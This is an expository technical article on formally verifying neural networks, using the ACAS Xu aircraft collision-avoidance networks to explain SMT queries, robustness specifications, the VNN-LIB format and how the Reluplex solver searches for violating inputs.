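# Automated and interactive proof for neural networks: SMT solvers such as Reluplex, and the properties they cannot readily prove

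## Two questions about one aircraft system: is the network safe, and is the algorithm right?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Computer scientists have applied it to ordinary software for decades and, more recently, to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training rather than from hand-written rules. Most of this work uses two kinds of tool. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver automatically searches for values that make a logical formula true. If it establishes that there are none, that result can serve as a proof. A proof assistant checks each step of a supplied proof of a theorem. The solver needs much less human labour, but the proof assistant can handle many more kinds of theorem.

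ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, raises questions for both tools. Its advice first came from an algorithm and later from neural networks that imitate the algorithm's results.

### From rules to a table, and from the table to 45 networks

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry an older system, TCAS, which tracks nearby traffic and tells pilots to climb or descend. Its logic consists of many hand-written rules, which assume that pilots respond in a set way, though they do not always do so. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. One pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS, TCAS did not reverse its advice to the other aircraft, and the two collided.

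The successor programme, ACAS X, dropped the rules. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory instead described the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists here of the states the two aircraft can be in, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a penalty for each unwelcome event. In one early version, the penalty was 1 for a near mid-air collision and 0.01 for a first alert. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the best policy has the lowest expected total penalty.

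A computer can find that policy by working backwards, using dynamic programming. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) computes the expected cost of each state with one step to go, then uses those costs to compute the costs with two steps to go, and so on up to a fixed horizon. A companion paper, *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011), specifies value iteration, a dynamic programming algorithm that repeats one cost update over all states. Both papers concern the early logic for climbing and descending. The published accounts of the Xu table mention only dynamic programming. Value iteration probably produced the table, but those accounts don't document it.

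The Xu table advises on turns. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There are five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" means carry on, and the other four are weak or strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The table holds a score for each advisory at each of 120 million grid points, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. (Some papers make the highest score the best. The verification literature mostly makes it the lowest.)

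The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned out the grid wherever the scores varied smoothly, which cut the size by a factor of 180 but still left more than 2 GB. That is a lot for the older hardware certified for use in aircraft, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. So in 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the scores (*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The network's best advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of states, but it did slightly better in simulation. Over 1.5 million encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network, compared with 1.55 with the table, probably because the network's scores vary smoothly between grid points, where the table's jump.

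Evaluating one large network took about fifty times as long as looking up the table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, removed the delay by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Together they occupy less than 3 MB. In 10 million simulated encounters, the networks matched a revised table on near collisions but reversed their advice slightly more often, in 3.1% of encounters against 2.7%. This was all prototype work, and *Policy Compression* acknowledged that certifying a neural network for an aircraft would be a serious difficulty.

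### Three claims one might want proved

An engineer who has to decide whether to trust such a system might ask for a proof of any of these statements:

- Near one given encounter, small changes in the measured distance, angles and speeds do not change the advisory that the network issues.
- Whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never issues "clear of conflict".
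- For every finite Markov decision process, whatever its states, probabilities and costs, the algorithm behind the table finds a policy that no other policy beats.

The statement about small changes is an instance of local robustness, the property that a network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input. The "clear of conflict" statement covers a whole region of encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved statements of this type for 42 of the 45 networks, using a solver they built for the purpose. Both statements are about a fixed network. Each network in the study has five inputs, five outputs, 300 hidden nodes and weights that no longer change. The optimality statement does not refer to weights or aircraft, and it does not limit the number of states.

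Neither kind of proof implies the other. If the optimality theorem holds, the table is the best one for the engineers' model, but the network departs from the table in some states, and the theorem does not establish whether those departures are harmless. A proof about the network, in turn, does not establish whether the table was worth imitating.

The theorem also applies only to the grid, which approximates positions and speeds that actually vary continuously. Sensors are noisy as well, so Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compute the costs as if the state were known exactly and then, in flight, average them over the states the aircraft might be in. This approximation works well on many problems, but optimality on the grid does not carry over to it.

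Even together, the two statements about the network do not prove that these aircraft will not collide. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* that most verification of the ACAS Xu networks has dealt with open-loop properties, which concern the network's answer at a single moment rather than a whole encounter in which the aircraft acts on one answer after another.

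### What the networks compute, and why tests do not settle it

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each node multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. In the ACAS Xu networks, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x). When x is positive, the node is active and outputs x. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs 0. The network has no loops, so it performs the same sequence of operations on every input.

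Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to work out by hand, with two inputs, three hidden nodes and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always sum to x₂, and the first adds any amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, so y is the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the layout but substitutes weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, of the kind that training produces, and it is no longer obvious what the network computes. If the output must never fall below the larger input, the new network fails for (4, 93), where it returns 92.79. Someone who tested only (3, 2) and (4, 9) would miss this failure, because the network returns 3.049 and 9.026 for those inputs.

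The blog post *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017) explains that a test checks one point, while the safety of a system usually depends on a whole class of inputs. No finite number of tests can cover an infinite class. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) likewise notes that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every encounter, because they cover only finitely many. Millions of simulations are still good evidence of how often things go wrong in typical traffic, but weak evidence that nothing ever goes wrong.

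Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces proofs that cover every input to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program for the factorial function always stops and always gives the right result. Turing could define "right" exactly, but most neural networks have no such definition, since nobody can write down mathematically which images show a cat. Researchers therefore settle for particular desirable properties, such as robustness. The claim about the algorithm behind the table resembles Turing's, because "the best policy" has an exact meaning. The claims about the network cover only the properties someone has chosen, so a network can satisfy all of them and still fail in some other way.

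### Satisfiability, and what an SMT solver adds

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. A SAT solver decides this for formulas whose variables can only be true or false. For example, setting p to false and q to true satisfies "(p or q) and not p". Adding "and not q" makes the formula unsatisfiable.

An SMT solver also accepts statements about numbers in place of the bare letters, as in "(x > 2 or x < 0) and x = 1". The SAT part of the solver treats the three comparisons as true-or-false variables and first tries making x > 2 and x = 1 both true. A second component, the theory solver, checks the arithmetic and finds that no x satisfies both. The SAT part then tries x < 0 with x = 1, which the theory solver also rules out. No combination remains, so the answer is UNSAT. If some value of x had worked, the solver would have answered SAT and returned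 that value.

To prove a property this way, one asks the solver for a violation. With Bollig's tidy network, the query could be whether there are real numbers x₁ and x₂ for which y is less than x₁. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y equals x₁. If x₁ is smaller, then y equals x₂, which is greater than x₁. Since y is never less than x₁, the solver returns UNSAT, and the property holds for every pair of real numbers. For the untidy network, if the query is whether y can be less than x₂, the solver returns SAT and might give (4, 93) as a violating input.

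The arithmetic here is linear, meaning the formula only adds variables and multiplies them by constants. ReLU is not linear, but it splits into two linear cases, active and inactive. A person can go through the cases for three hidden nodes on paper, but 300 nodes have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query in its language. A verifier can be sound without being complete. For example, suppose a verifier tracks only the lowest and highest value each node can take, and is given the tidy network with both inputs between 0 and 1. It calculates that the first and second hidden nodes each lie between 0 and 1 and the third is 0, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This is correct, as soundness requires. But the output never exceeds 1, and the verifier cannot prove this because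 the separate ranges don't record that the first two nodes cannot both be 1 at once. Albarghouthi classifies methods of this sort as approximate verification, and those that solve the exact constraints as complete verification.

The third word, decidable, describes a class of formulas, not a tool. A class is decidable if some algorithm finishes with the right answer for every formula in it, though the algorithm may take too long to be practical. Linear arithmetic over the real numbers is decidable. Bollig proves this by turning formulas into automata, simple abstract machines that read a real number as an infinite string of digits.

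### What a proof assistant is for

A query of this kind cannot express the optimality claim, which covers every finite Markov decision process. A solver can assign a variable to each input of Bollig's network, which has two, or of an ACAS Xu network, which has five. But a finite Markov decision process can have any number of states, and the algorithm may repeat its update any number of times, so no fixed list of numerical variables describes every case. A solver could check whether some policy beats the computed one in a single small process, but the result would apply only to that process.

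Proof assistants are designed for general theorems. The best known are Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean. Their languages can express most of mathematics, including statements that begin "for every" or "there exists" and range over functions, sets or programs. They also allow induction, which proves a statement for every number of steps by proving the first case and then proving that each case implies the next. A user states the theorem and supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects any that does not follow. Trusting the result then mainly requires trusting the kernel and the statement of the theorem. Readers must still examine that statement, because the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid, not whether the theorem is the intended one.

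An SMT solver finds its own proof, in a language narrow enough for the search to be mechanical, while a proof assistant mainly checks a proof that it receives. Proof assistants do include search procedures that fill in routine steps, and some of them call on SMT solvers. But no algorithm can settle every statement in a language as rich as theirs, and a person or another program usually has to supply the central idea of a proof. An engineer with 45 networks and a list of forbidden advisories can therefore start the solver and wait. To prove the theorem about every Markov decision process, someone must first provide a proof detailed enough for a machine to follow.

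## Writing robustness as a satisfiability problem

An engineer has to turn "small changes do not change the advisory" into a formula before running the solver. Most of that translation is routine, but deciding which changes to allow takes judgement.

### From "every input" to "is there one?"

Take a network that receives a list of numbers and returns one score per class. Albarghouthi writes "class" for the index of the highest score. The network is locally robust at an input x̂, with radius ε, if

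class(x′) = class(x̂) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here ‖x′ − x̂‖∞ is the ℓ∞ norm of the difference, the largest change in any single number. The allowed inputs form a box around x̂. Each number may change by up to ε in either direction, and all of them may change at once. Katz and colleagues apply this definition to the ACAS Xu networks, except that those networks choose the output with the lowest score. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that limits how far the output may change instead of requiring the same class, so it also suits networks whose outputs are quantities.

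The statement "for every x′, if P then Q" is false exactly when some x′ satisfies P and violates Q. The query therefore combines P with the negation of Q, and the solver searches for an x′ that satisfies both. For robustness, P is the condition that x′ lies in the box, and the negation of Q is the condition that some other class gets the top score. If the solver returns UNSAT, the network is robust at x̂. A SAT result comes with an adversarial input, a slightly changed version of x̂ that the network classifies differently.

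With more than two classes, "some other class wins" becomes a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative states that a particular other class scores at least as high as the original class. An ACAS Xu query has four alternatives because the network chooses among five advisories. Albarghouthi's definition of the class assumes that no two scores tie for the top, but a query has to either count a tie as a violation or not. If it does, an UNSAT result proves slightly more than the definition requires.

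### The network as a list of constraints

The solver also needs to know how the scores depend on the input. Katz and colleagues give each hidden node two variables, here called b for its value before ReLU and f for its value after. The whole query then consists of these lines:

- For each input xᵢ, two bounds: x̂ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x̂ᵢ + ε.
- For each hidden node, a linear equation: b equals the weighted sum of the previous layer's values, plus the node's constant.
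- For each hidden node, the constraint f = ReLU(b), which means "b ≥ 0 and f = b, or b < 0 and f = 0".
- For each output, another linear equation, usually without a ReLU.
- For the violation, the disjunction over rival classes.

The weights are fixed after training, so everything except the ReLU constraints is linear. If the weights were also unknowns, as they are during training, their products with the node values would be nonlinear.

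The encoding of one ACAS Xu network has 610 variables (5 inputs, 5 outputs and two for each of the 300 hidden nodes), 305 equations and 300 ReLU constraints. General-purpose SMT solvers have no built-in ReLU, so Katz and colleagues wrote each ReLU as an if-then-else expression when they ran such solvers for comparison. Reluplex accepts "f = ReLU(b)" as a basic constraint, and its search relies on this.

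### A robustness query worked by hand

Consider a network with one input, two hidden nodes and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

It computes the absolute value of x. Suppose that an input belongs to class A when y is at least 0.5 and to class B otherwise. At x = 1 the output is 1, so the class is A. There is only one rival, and the violation needs no disjunction. The query for radius ε is:

b₁ = x and f₁ = ReLU(b₁)
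b₂ = −x and f₂ = ReLU(b₂)
y = f₁ + f₂
1 − ε ≤ x ≤ 1 + ε
y < 0.5

With ε = 0.4, x lies between 0.6 and 1.4. Then b₁ is positive, so the first node is active and f₁ = x. Since b₂ is negative, the second node is inactive and f₂ = 0. So y = x, which is at least 0.6 and contradicts y < 0.5. The answer is UNSAT, which means that none of the infinitely many inputs between 0.6 and 1.4 gives y < 0.5.

With ε = 0.6, x can be as low as 0.4. The nodes are in the same states as before and y still equals x, but any x that is at least 0.4 and less than 0.5 satisfies every line. The solver might return x = 0.45, with f₁ = 0.45, f₂ = 0 and y = 0.45. Anyone can check this answer by running the network on 0.45.

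At ε = 0.5, the result depends on whether the query counts an output of exactly 0.5 as class A. The query above does, and the lowest reachable output is 0.5, so it is UNSAT. If the condition were y ≤ 0.5 instead, the solver would return x = 0.5. At ε = 2, the box runs from −1 to 3, and its bounds no longer determine which node is active. The solver may then have to consider the cases separately, which accounts for most of the computation in large networks.

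A smaller box lies inside a larger one with the same centre, so a network that is robust at one radius is robust at every smaller radius. An engineer can therefore approximate the largest safe radius by binary search. Katz and colleagues tried five radii, from 0.01 to 0.1, at five arbitrary inputs to one ACAS Xu network. The network was robust at all five radii for three of the inputs. For the other two, it was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05.

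### Other properties that fit the same form

The box need not be small or surround a particular input. The "clear of conflict" rule for an approaching intruder uses a fixed region: a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an angle within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost directly opposite), and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft itself and 960 for the intruder. A violation is an input in this region for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. The query joins four comparisons with "and", because "clear of conflict" must score lower than all four other advisories, whereas a robustness violation needs only one rival to beat the original output. The region can also have several parts. Another rule covers intruders far to the left or right, and its query joins two ranges of angles with "or".

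Some properties set a range for the network's output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which networks from Collins Aerospace estimate the remaining working life of an aircraft component. The benchmark's "if-then" properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in given ranges.

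Monotonicity relates two inputs. A database may use a network to estimate how many records a search will return, and a broader search should never get a lower estimate. To express this, the SMT query contains two copies of the network, with the same weights but separate variables. It requires the second input to be at least as large as the first, and the second output to be smaller than the first. If the solver returns UNSAT, no such pair exists.

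Two copies of the network can also encode global robustness, which covers all inputs at once. Katz and colleagues define it as the requirement that whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, each output score differs by at most ε. A violation is a pair of inputs within δ of each other for which some score differs by more than ε.

The definition compares scores because comparing classes would usually make the property impossible to satisfy. In the absolute-value network, the scores for two inputs never differ by more than the inputs do, so the network is globally robust whenever ε is at least δ. But the input 0.499 falls in class B and 0.501 in class A, and a similar pair exists however small δ is. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a compromise, confidence-based robustness, which permits changes of class only for inputs near the boundary between classes. Global robustness is also much harder to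 prove than local robustness, because the second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs and the search is not limited to a small box of inputs. Katz and colleagues managed to prove it only on small networks.

ReLUs can also express other functions. The larger of two numbers, max(a, b), equals b + ReLU(a − b), because the ReLU term is the amount by which a exceeds b, or zero if it doesn't. Repeating this step gives the maximum of any list of fixed length, so a query can include a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image. An absolute value takes two ReLUs, as in the worked example.

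### VNN-LIB, the common file format

Most verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and the property from a file in VNN-LIB, a query language based on the one that SMT solvers use. In VNN-LIB 2.0, after a line that states the version, the worked example with ε = 0.6 looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
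(assert (>= X[0] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.6))
(assert (<  Y[0] 0.5))
```

The layer equations do not appear, because the solver takes them from the ONNX file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain that this separation is deliberate because it lets people verify the file they will deploy instead of a copy rewritten as formulas.

The original version of the language was much more limited. It had no arrays, so every input needed its own lines. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, the one-line definition of robustness grows to a couple of thousand lines for an image classifier with 792 inputs and ten classes. A query could mention only one network, with one input and one output. People who needed two copies had to merge them into a single ONNX file, which was no longer the file they would deploy. Merging also kept solvers from reusing results about one copy for the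 other. To make the permitted output range depend on the input, the designers of one benchmark had to add connections that carried the inputs through to the output layer. Because version 1.0 had no official grammar, different solvers accepted incompatible variants of it.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar and gives every query an exact mathematical meaning, which its designers also wrote out in the proof assistant Agda. Queries can now cover several networks, several inputs and outputs, and the values of hidden nodes. A declaration can state that two networks are the same, as monotonicity requires, or that they share a structure but have different weights, which helps when comparing a network with a retrained or compressed version. A query must also specify the type of number. The word "real"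 in the example lets the solver treat the network as exact arithmetic, but computers round, which affects how far an UNSAT answer can be trusted.

By the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 specification. Four benchmarks in the second track existed only in that version, including one with 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks. Ladner and colleagues report that most tools could read most of the new files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file used a construct they did not support.

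Version 2.0 still has no "for every" quantifier, so users have to negate the property before writing it down. In two higher-level languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, the user writes the property in its natural form and links it to a dataset, and the software generates the queries.

### What the formula leaves to people

The encoding does not determine the radius ε. Katz and colleagues expect different inputs to have different safe radii, and say that people will have to set the acceptable thresholds individually. The choice has a large effect on the results. Ladner and colleagues list image classifiers of one design, trained separately for two radii on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When each colour value could change by 2/255, or two brightness steps, a verifier could prove that the network was both correct and robust for 66% of the test images. For 8/255, the figure was 35%.

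Whoever writes the query must also choose a norm. The ℓ∞ norm applies the same limit to the change in every input, which is natural for pixels but awkward for an aircraft network, whose inputs include feet, radians and feet per second. The writer then has to decide how many feet of distance count as much as one radian of angle. Limiting the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm) keeps the query linear, since it needs only absolute values. Limiting the ordinary straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm) introduces squares, which cannot be expressed in linear arithmetic.

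A rule can also have an exact formula and still not describe what the engineers need. One of the ACAS Xu rules stated that for a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory. Reluplex correctly found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may continue to do so even when the intruder is far away.

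Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a specification should cover only the inputs that a network will actually encounter, but that in most cases nobody can define that set mathematically. Small boxes around known examples are a substitute, and for images often a poor one. If a camera moves slightly and the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, a person sees no difference, but some pixels along the edge of a black object on a white background change from fully black to fully white. A box wide enough to include the shifted picture would include every possible picture. Even a narrow box consists mostly of pictures with faint noise that no camera is likely to produce. Proofs over such boxes are useful against an adversary who can alter individual pixels, but provide little assurance for a camera on a moving vehicle.

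### Encoding more realistic changes

The usual reply is that the box can bound quantities other than pixel values. Researchers can train a second network, a generator, that takes an image and a few numbers describing a change and produces the changed image. They connect the generator's output to the classifier's input and treat the two as one network. The solver receives the same kind of query as before, but the bounds now apply to the numbers that describe the change.

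The developers of the verifier Marabou contributed a benchmark of this sort, in which the generator slants images of handwritten digits and the solver checks whether the classifier still labels them correctly. Another benchmark uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. With a generator in front, the combined network has only four inputs. Two give the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and the other two, which range from −0.8 to 0.8, represent changes in the environment. The same construction could cover fog or rain if someone trained a generator to render them.

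Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If its fog does not look like real fog, the result may not hold on real roads, and "looks like real fog" is as hard to define mathematically as "shows a cat". A solver can check some aspects of a generator. In one benchmark, the generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, and the solver searches for an image in which the vehicle appears to be at a different distance. But a second trained network estimates the apparent distance, so the check depends on that network's accuracy.

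Robustness to camera motion can be specified without a generator. For the MetaRoom benchmark, researchers used a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to compute what a camera would see as it moved slightly, and recorded the lowest and highest value that each pixel reached. These ranges form a box that contains every view along the movement, but also many combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce. The movements are much smaller than those a robot's camera makes in normal use, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation.

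Text requires a different approach, because adding 0.01 to a word means nothing. The safeNLP benchmark starts from sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Its designers changed the characters, words or whole phrasing of each sentence to generate variants meant to keep its meaning. A language model then turned each variant into a vector of 30 numbers, and for each sentence, the designers drew the smallest box containing all its vectors. The solver checks that a small classifier gives the same label throughout the box. The proof does not cover the language model, and the box may exclude new paraphrases or include sentences with a different meaning.

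## How Reluplex searches for a violating input

A solver could settle a query by going through the combinations of active and inactive nodes. Once it assumes a state for each node, all the constraints are linear, and it can quickly check whether they have a solution. The answer is SAT if any combination has one and UNSAT otherwise.

The number of combinations doubles with every node and reaches about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues report that this growth occurs in practice as well as in theory. Before their work, even specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

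Other researchers had avoided the cases by proving less. One technique considered a box so small that no node changes state inside it. This leaves a single linear problem, but how to handle an input at which some node is about to switch is unclear. Another technique replaced the box with a finite set of points, so its answer depended on the assumption that those points represented the rest. Reluplex keeps the whole box and the exact ReLU function, and tries to skip most of the cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and its name combines "ReLU" with "simplex".

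### The simplex method

Simplex gives every variable a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. It arranges the equations in a tableau, in which each row expresses one variable in terms of others. The variables on the left of the rows are called basic, and the ones on the right non-basic. All values start at 0, which satisfies the equations. Some values may be outside their bounds, and the algorithm tries to bring them inside while keeping the equations satisfied.

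Reluplex changes the values of variables using two operations, update and pivot. An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. A basic variable's value is determined by the non-basic variables, so to change it directly, the solver first performs a pivot, which rearranges a row so that the basic variable swaps places with a non-basic one.

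For example, suppose that p and q lie between 0 and 1, and that s = p + q must be at least 3. At the start s is 0, which is too low. The solver pivots s with p, so the row becomes p = s − q, and updates s to 3. Now p is 3, which is too high. The solver pivots p with q, which gives q = s − p, and updates p to 1. Now q is 2, which is too high. To lower q, the solver would have to lower s, which is already at its minimum, or raise p, which is already at its maximum, so the answer is UNSAT. The final row shows that q must be at least 2 if s is at least 3 and p is at most 1.

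If every variable ends up within its bounds, the answer is SAT, and the current values are a solution. In other applications, simplex then looks for the best solution by some measure, but a verification query needs only one.

### Repairing a ReLU before splitting on it

The tableau can hold only linear equations, so it includes the equations between layers but not f = ReLU(b). Reluplex therefore keeps a separate list of the pairs (b, f). During the search, a pair may temporarily violate f = ReLU(b), for example with b = 0 and f = 0.5, just as a variable in simplex may temporarily be out of bounds. The solver returns SAT only when every variable is within its bounds and every pair satisfies f = ReLU(b).

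The solver can repair a wrong pair by setting f to ReLU(b) or by setting b to f. Either repair is an update, which can only change a non-basic variable, so if the variable is basic, the solver pivots first. A repair often pushes some other variable out of bounds. The implementation by Katz and colleagues always corrects out-of-bounds variables first, using ordinary simplex steps, and then returns to any pairs that are still wrong.

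If a pair keeps going wrong after repeated repairs, the solver splits the query in two. In one branch the node is active, so b is at least 0 and f equals b. In the other it is inactive, so b is at most 0 and f is 0. Katz and colleagues counted the repairs and ReLU-related pivots for each pair and split when the count reached five, a threshold they found to work well by experiment. If the solver instead split on every ReLU at the start, it would have to solve one linear problem for each combination of active and inactive nodes. The hope is that most pairs can be repaired without a split.

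### A violating input found without a split

Katz and colleagues illustrate the rules on a network with one input x, two hidden nodes and one output y. The equations they print give y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the absolute value of x, although they describe the output as always equal to the input. Their example restricts x to between 0 and 1, where the two functions agree, so the difference does not affect it. The query is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1.

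To set up the tableau, the solver adds one extra variable for each equation:

a₁ = b₁ − x
a₂ = b₂ + x
a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂

Each extra variable has lower and upper bounds of 0, so an equation of the network holds exactly when its extra variable is within those bounds.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
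| Raise y to its lower bound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pivot a₃ with f₁, reset a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair the first pair by raising b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Pivot a₁ with x, reset a₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pivot a₂ with b₂, reset a₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search works backwards from the output. Since y must be 0.5, the solver raises f₁, then b₁, then the input x. The second pivot-free repair restores f₁ = ReLU(b₁), but the new value of b₁ no longer matches x, and the last two rows fix that. Every value is now within its bounds, f₁ = ReLU(0.5) and f₂ = ReLU(−0.5), so the solver returns SAT with x = 0.5. It does this without deciding in advance whether either node is active.

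### Two queries with no solution

To return UNSAT, the solver has to exclude every input, which it does mainly by using bounds on the variables. Each row of the tableau limits the variable on its left. If y = f₁ + f₂, then y is at least the sum of the lower bounds of f₁ and f₂ and at most the sum of their upper bounds. If a variable has a negative coefficient, its lower and upper bounds switch places in these sums. When a row gives a tighter bound than the current one, the solver keeps the tighter bound, which may let it tighten others.

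The earlier robustness query on the absolute-value network restricts x to between 0.6 and 1.4 and y to at most 0.5. The bounds on x make b₁ at least 0.6 and b₂ at most −0.6. This fixes the state of both nodes and raises the lower bound of y to 0.6, which is above the query's upper bound of 0.5, so the solver returns UNSAT without splitting.

In the next query, x ranges from −1 to 1 and y must be at least 1.5. The maximum of y is 1, so the answer should again be UNSAT, but the repair rules alone would never produce it. The solver might set y and f₁ to 1.5, then raise b₁ and x to match. But x cannot exceed 1, and once x and b₁ are back at 1, the first pair is wrong. If the solver lowers f₁ to 1, f₂ must be 0.5 to keep y at 1.5, but b₂ is −1, so the second pair is wrong. Setting f₂ to 0 forces f₁ back to 1.5, and the repairs start again.

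Forward interval bounds, which run from the input to the output, do not settle the query either. Both b₁ and b₂ lie between −1 and 1, so f₁ and f₂ lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. That range includes 1.5 because the intervals do not record that x and −x cannot both be positive.

After splitting on the first node, the solver can settle the query from the bounds alone. If the first node is active, x is at least 0, so b₂ is at most 0 and f₂ is 0. Then y equals f₁, which is at most 1. If the first node is inactive, f₁ is 0 and y equals f₂, which is also at most 1. Both branches contradict y ≥ 1.5, so the solver returns UNSAT. It examines two cases instead of four because the first node's state determines the second's.

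A solver that also propagated bounds backwards from the output could avoid even this split. If y is at least 1.5 and f₂ is at most 1, then f₁ is at least 0.5, which requires x to be at least 0.5. The same argument for the other node requires −x to be at least 0.5, which contradicts the first bound. The published rules of Reluplex do not include all of these steps.

In a large network, one split can determine many other nodes in this way. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough for the bounds to fix the rest. Ordinary simplex programs tighten bounds sparingly because the calculation takes time. In Reluplex, each ReLU fixed by the bounds may halve the remaining work, so the implementation tightened bounds using one row after every pivot and using the whole tableau every few thousand pivots.

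### Going back several splits at once

When a lower bound rises above an upper bound, the current branch is impossible, and the solver has to undo a split, which need not be the latest one, and try the other case. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth and would arise whatever it assumed at splits six, seven and eight. It can then drop those three and go straight to the other case of split five. This technique, called conflict analysis, is standard in SAT and SMT solvers. It requires the solver to track which splits each bound depends on.

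Katz and colleagues also describe a shortcut for nodes that are almost settled. If the lower bound of b is slightly below 0, the solver can temporarily raise it to 0 and treat the node as active. Any violating input it finds this way is genuine. If it finds none, the property is still unproven, because a violation might lie in the small range it left out.

### Why the answers are right, and why the search ends

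Katz and colleagues prove that the rules are sound for both SAT and UNSAT answers. The SAT case is simple because the solver returns SAT only when the current values satisfy every equation, bound and ReLU pair, and its bounds are never looser than the original ones.

Reluplex returns UNSAT when it has closed every branch of the search. With exact arithmetic, this proves that no violating input exists, because every step keeps any such input in some branch. A pivot only rewrites the equations, so the input still satisfies them. An update changes the solver's current guess but does not exclude any inputs. A tightened bound follows from the equations and the old bounds, so the input satisfies it too. A split puts the input in one of two branches, depending on whether the node is active for that input. The solver cannot correctly close a branch that contains a violating input. However, the implementation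 used floating-point arithmetic for speed, which can introduce rounding errors.

The paper proves completeness in the sense that, for every query, some finite sequence of steps leads to an answer. The proof uses brute force, splitting on every ReLU and then running simplex on each resulting linear problem. Simplex can cycle forever if it chooses its pivots badly, but well-known pivot rules, such as Bland's rule, prevent this.

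The limit on repairs guarantees that the search reaches an answer, even though Reluplex does not make all the splits first. Simplex finishes in a finite number of steps between repairs. The solver can repair each pair only a fixed number of times before it splits, and it never needs to split on the same ReLU twice in one branch. Because a network has finitely many ReLUs, every branch ends. In the example with y ≥ 1.5, the limit stops the cycle of repairs.

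### How long the search can take

The search is guaranteed to end, but not within any useful time limit. Katz and colleagues argued that no algorithm is likely to be fast on every query, because the problem is NP-complete.

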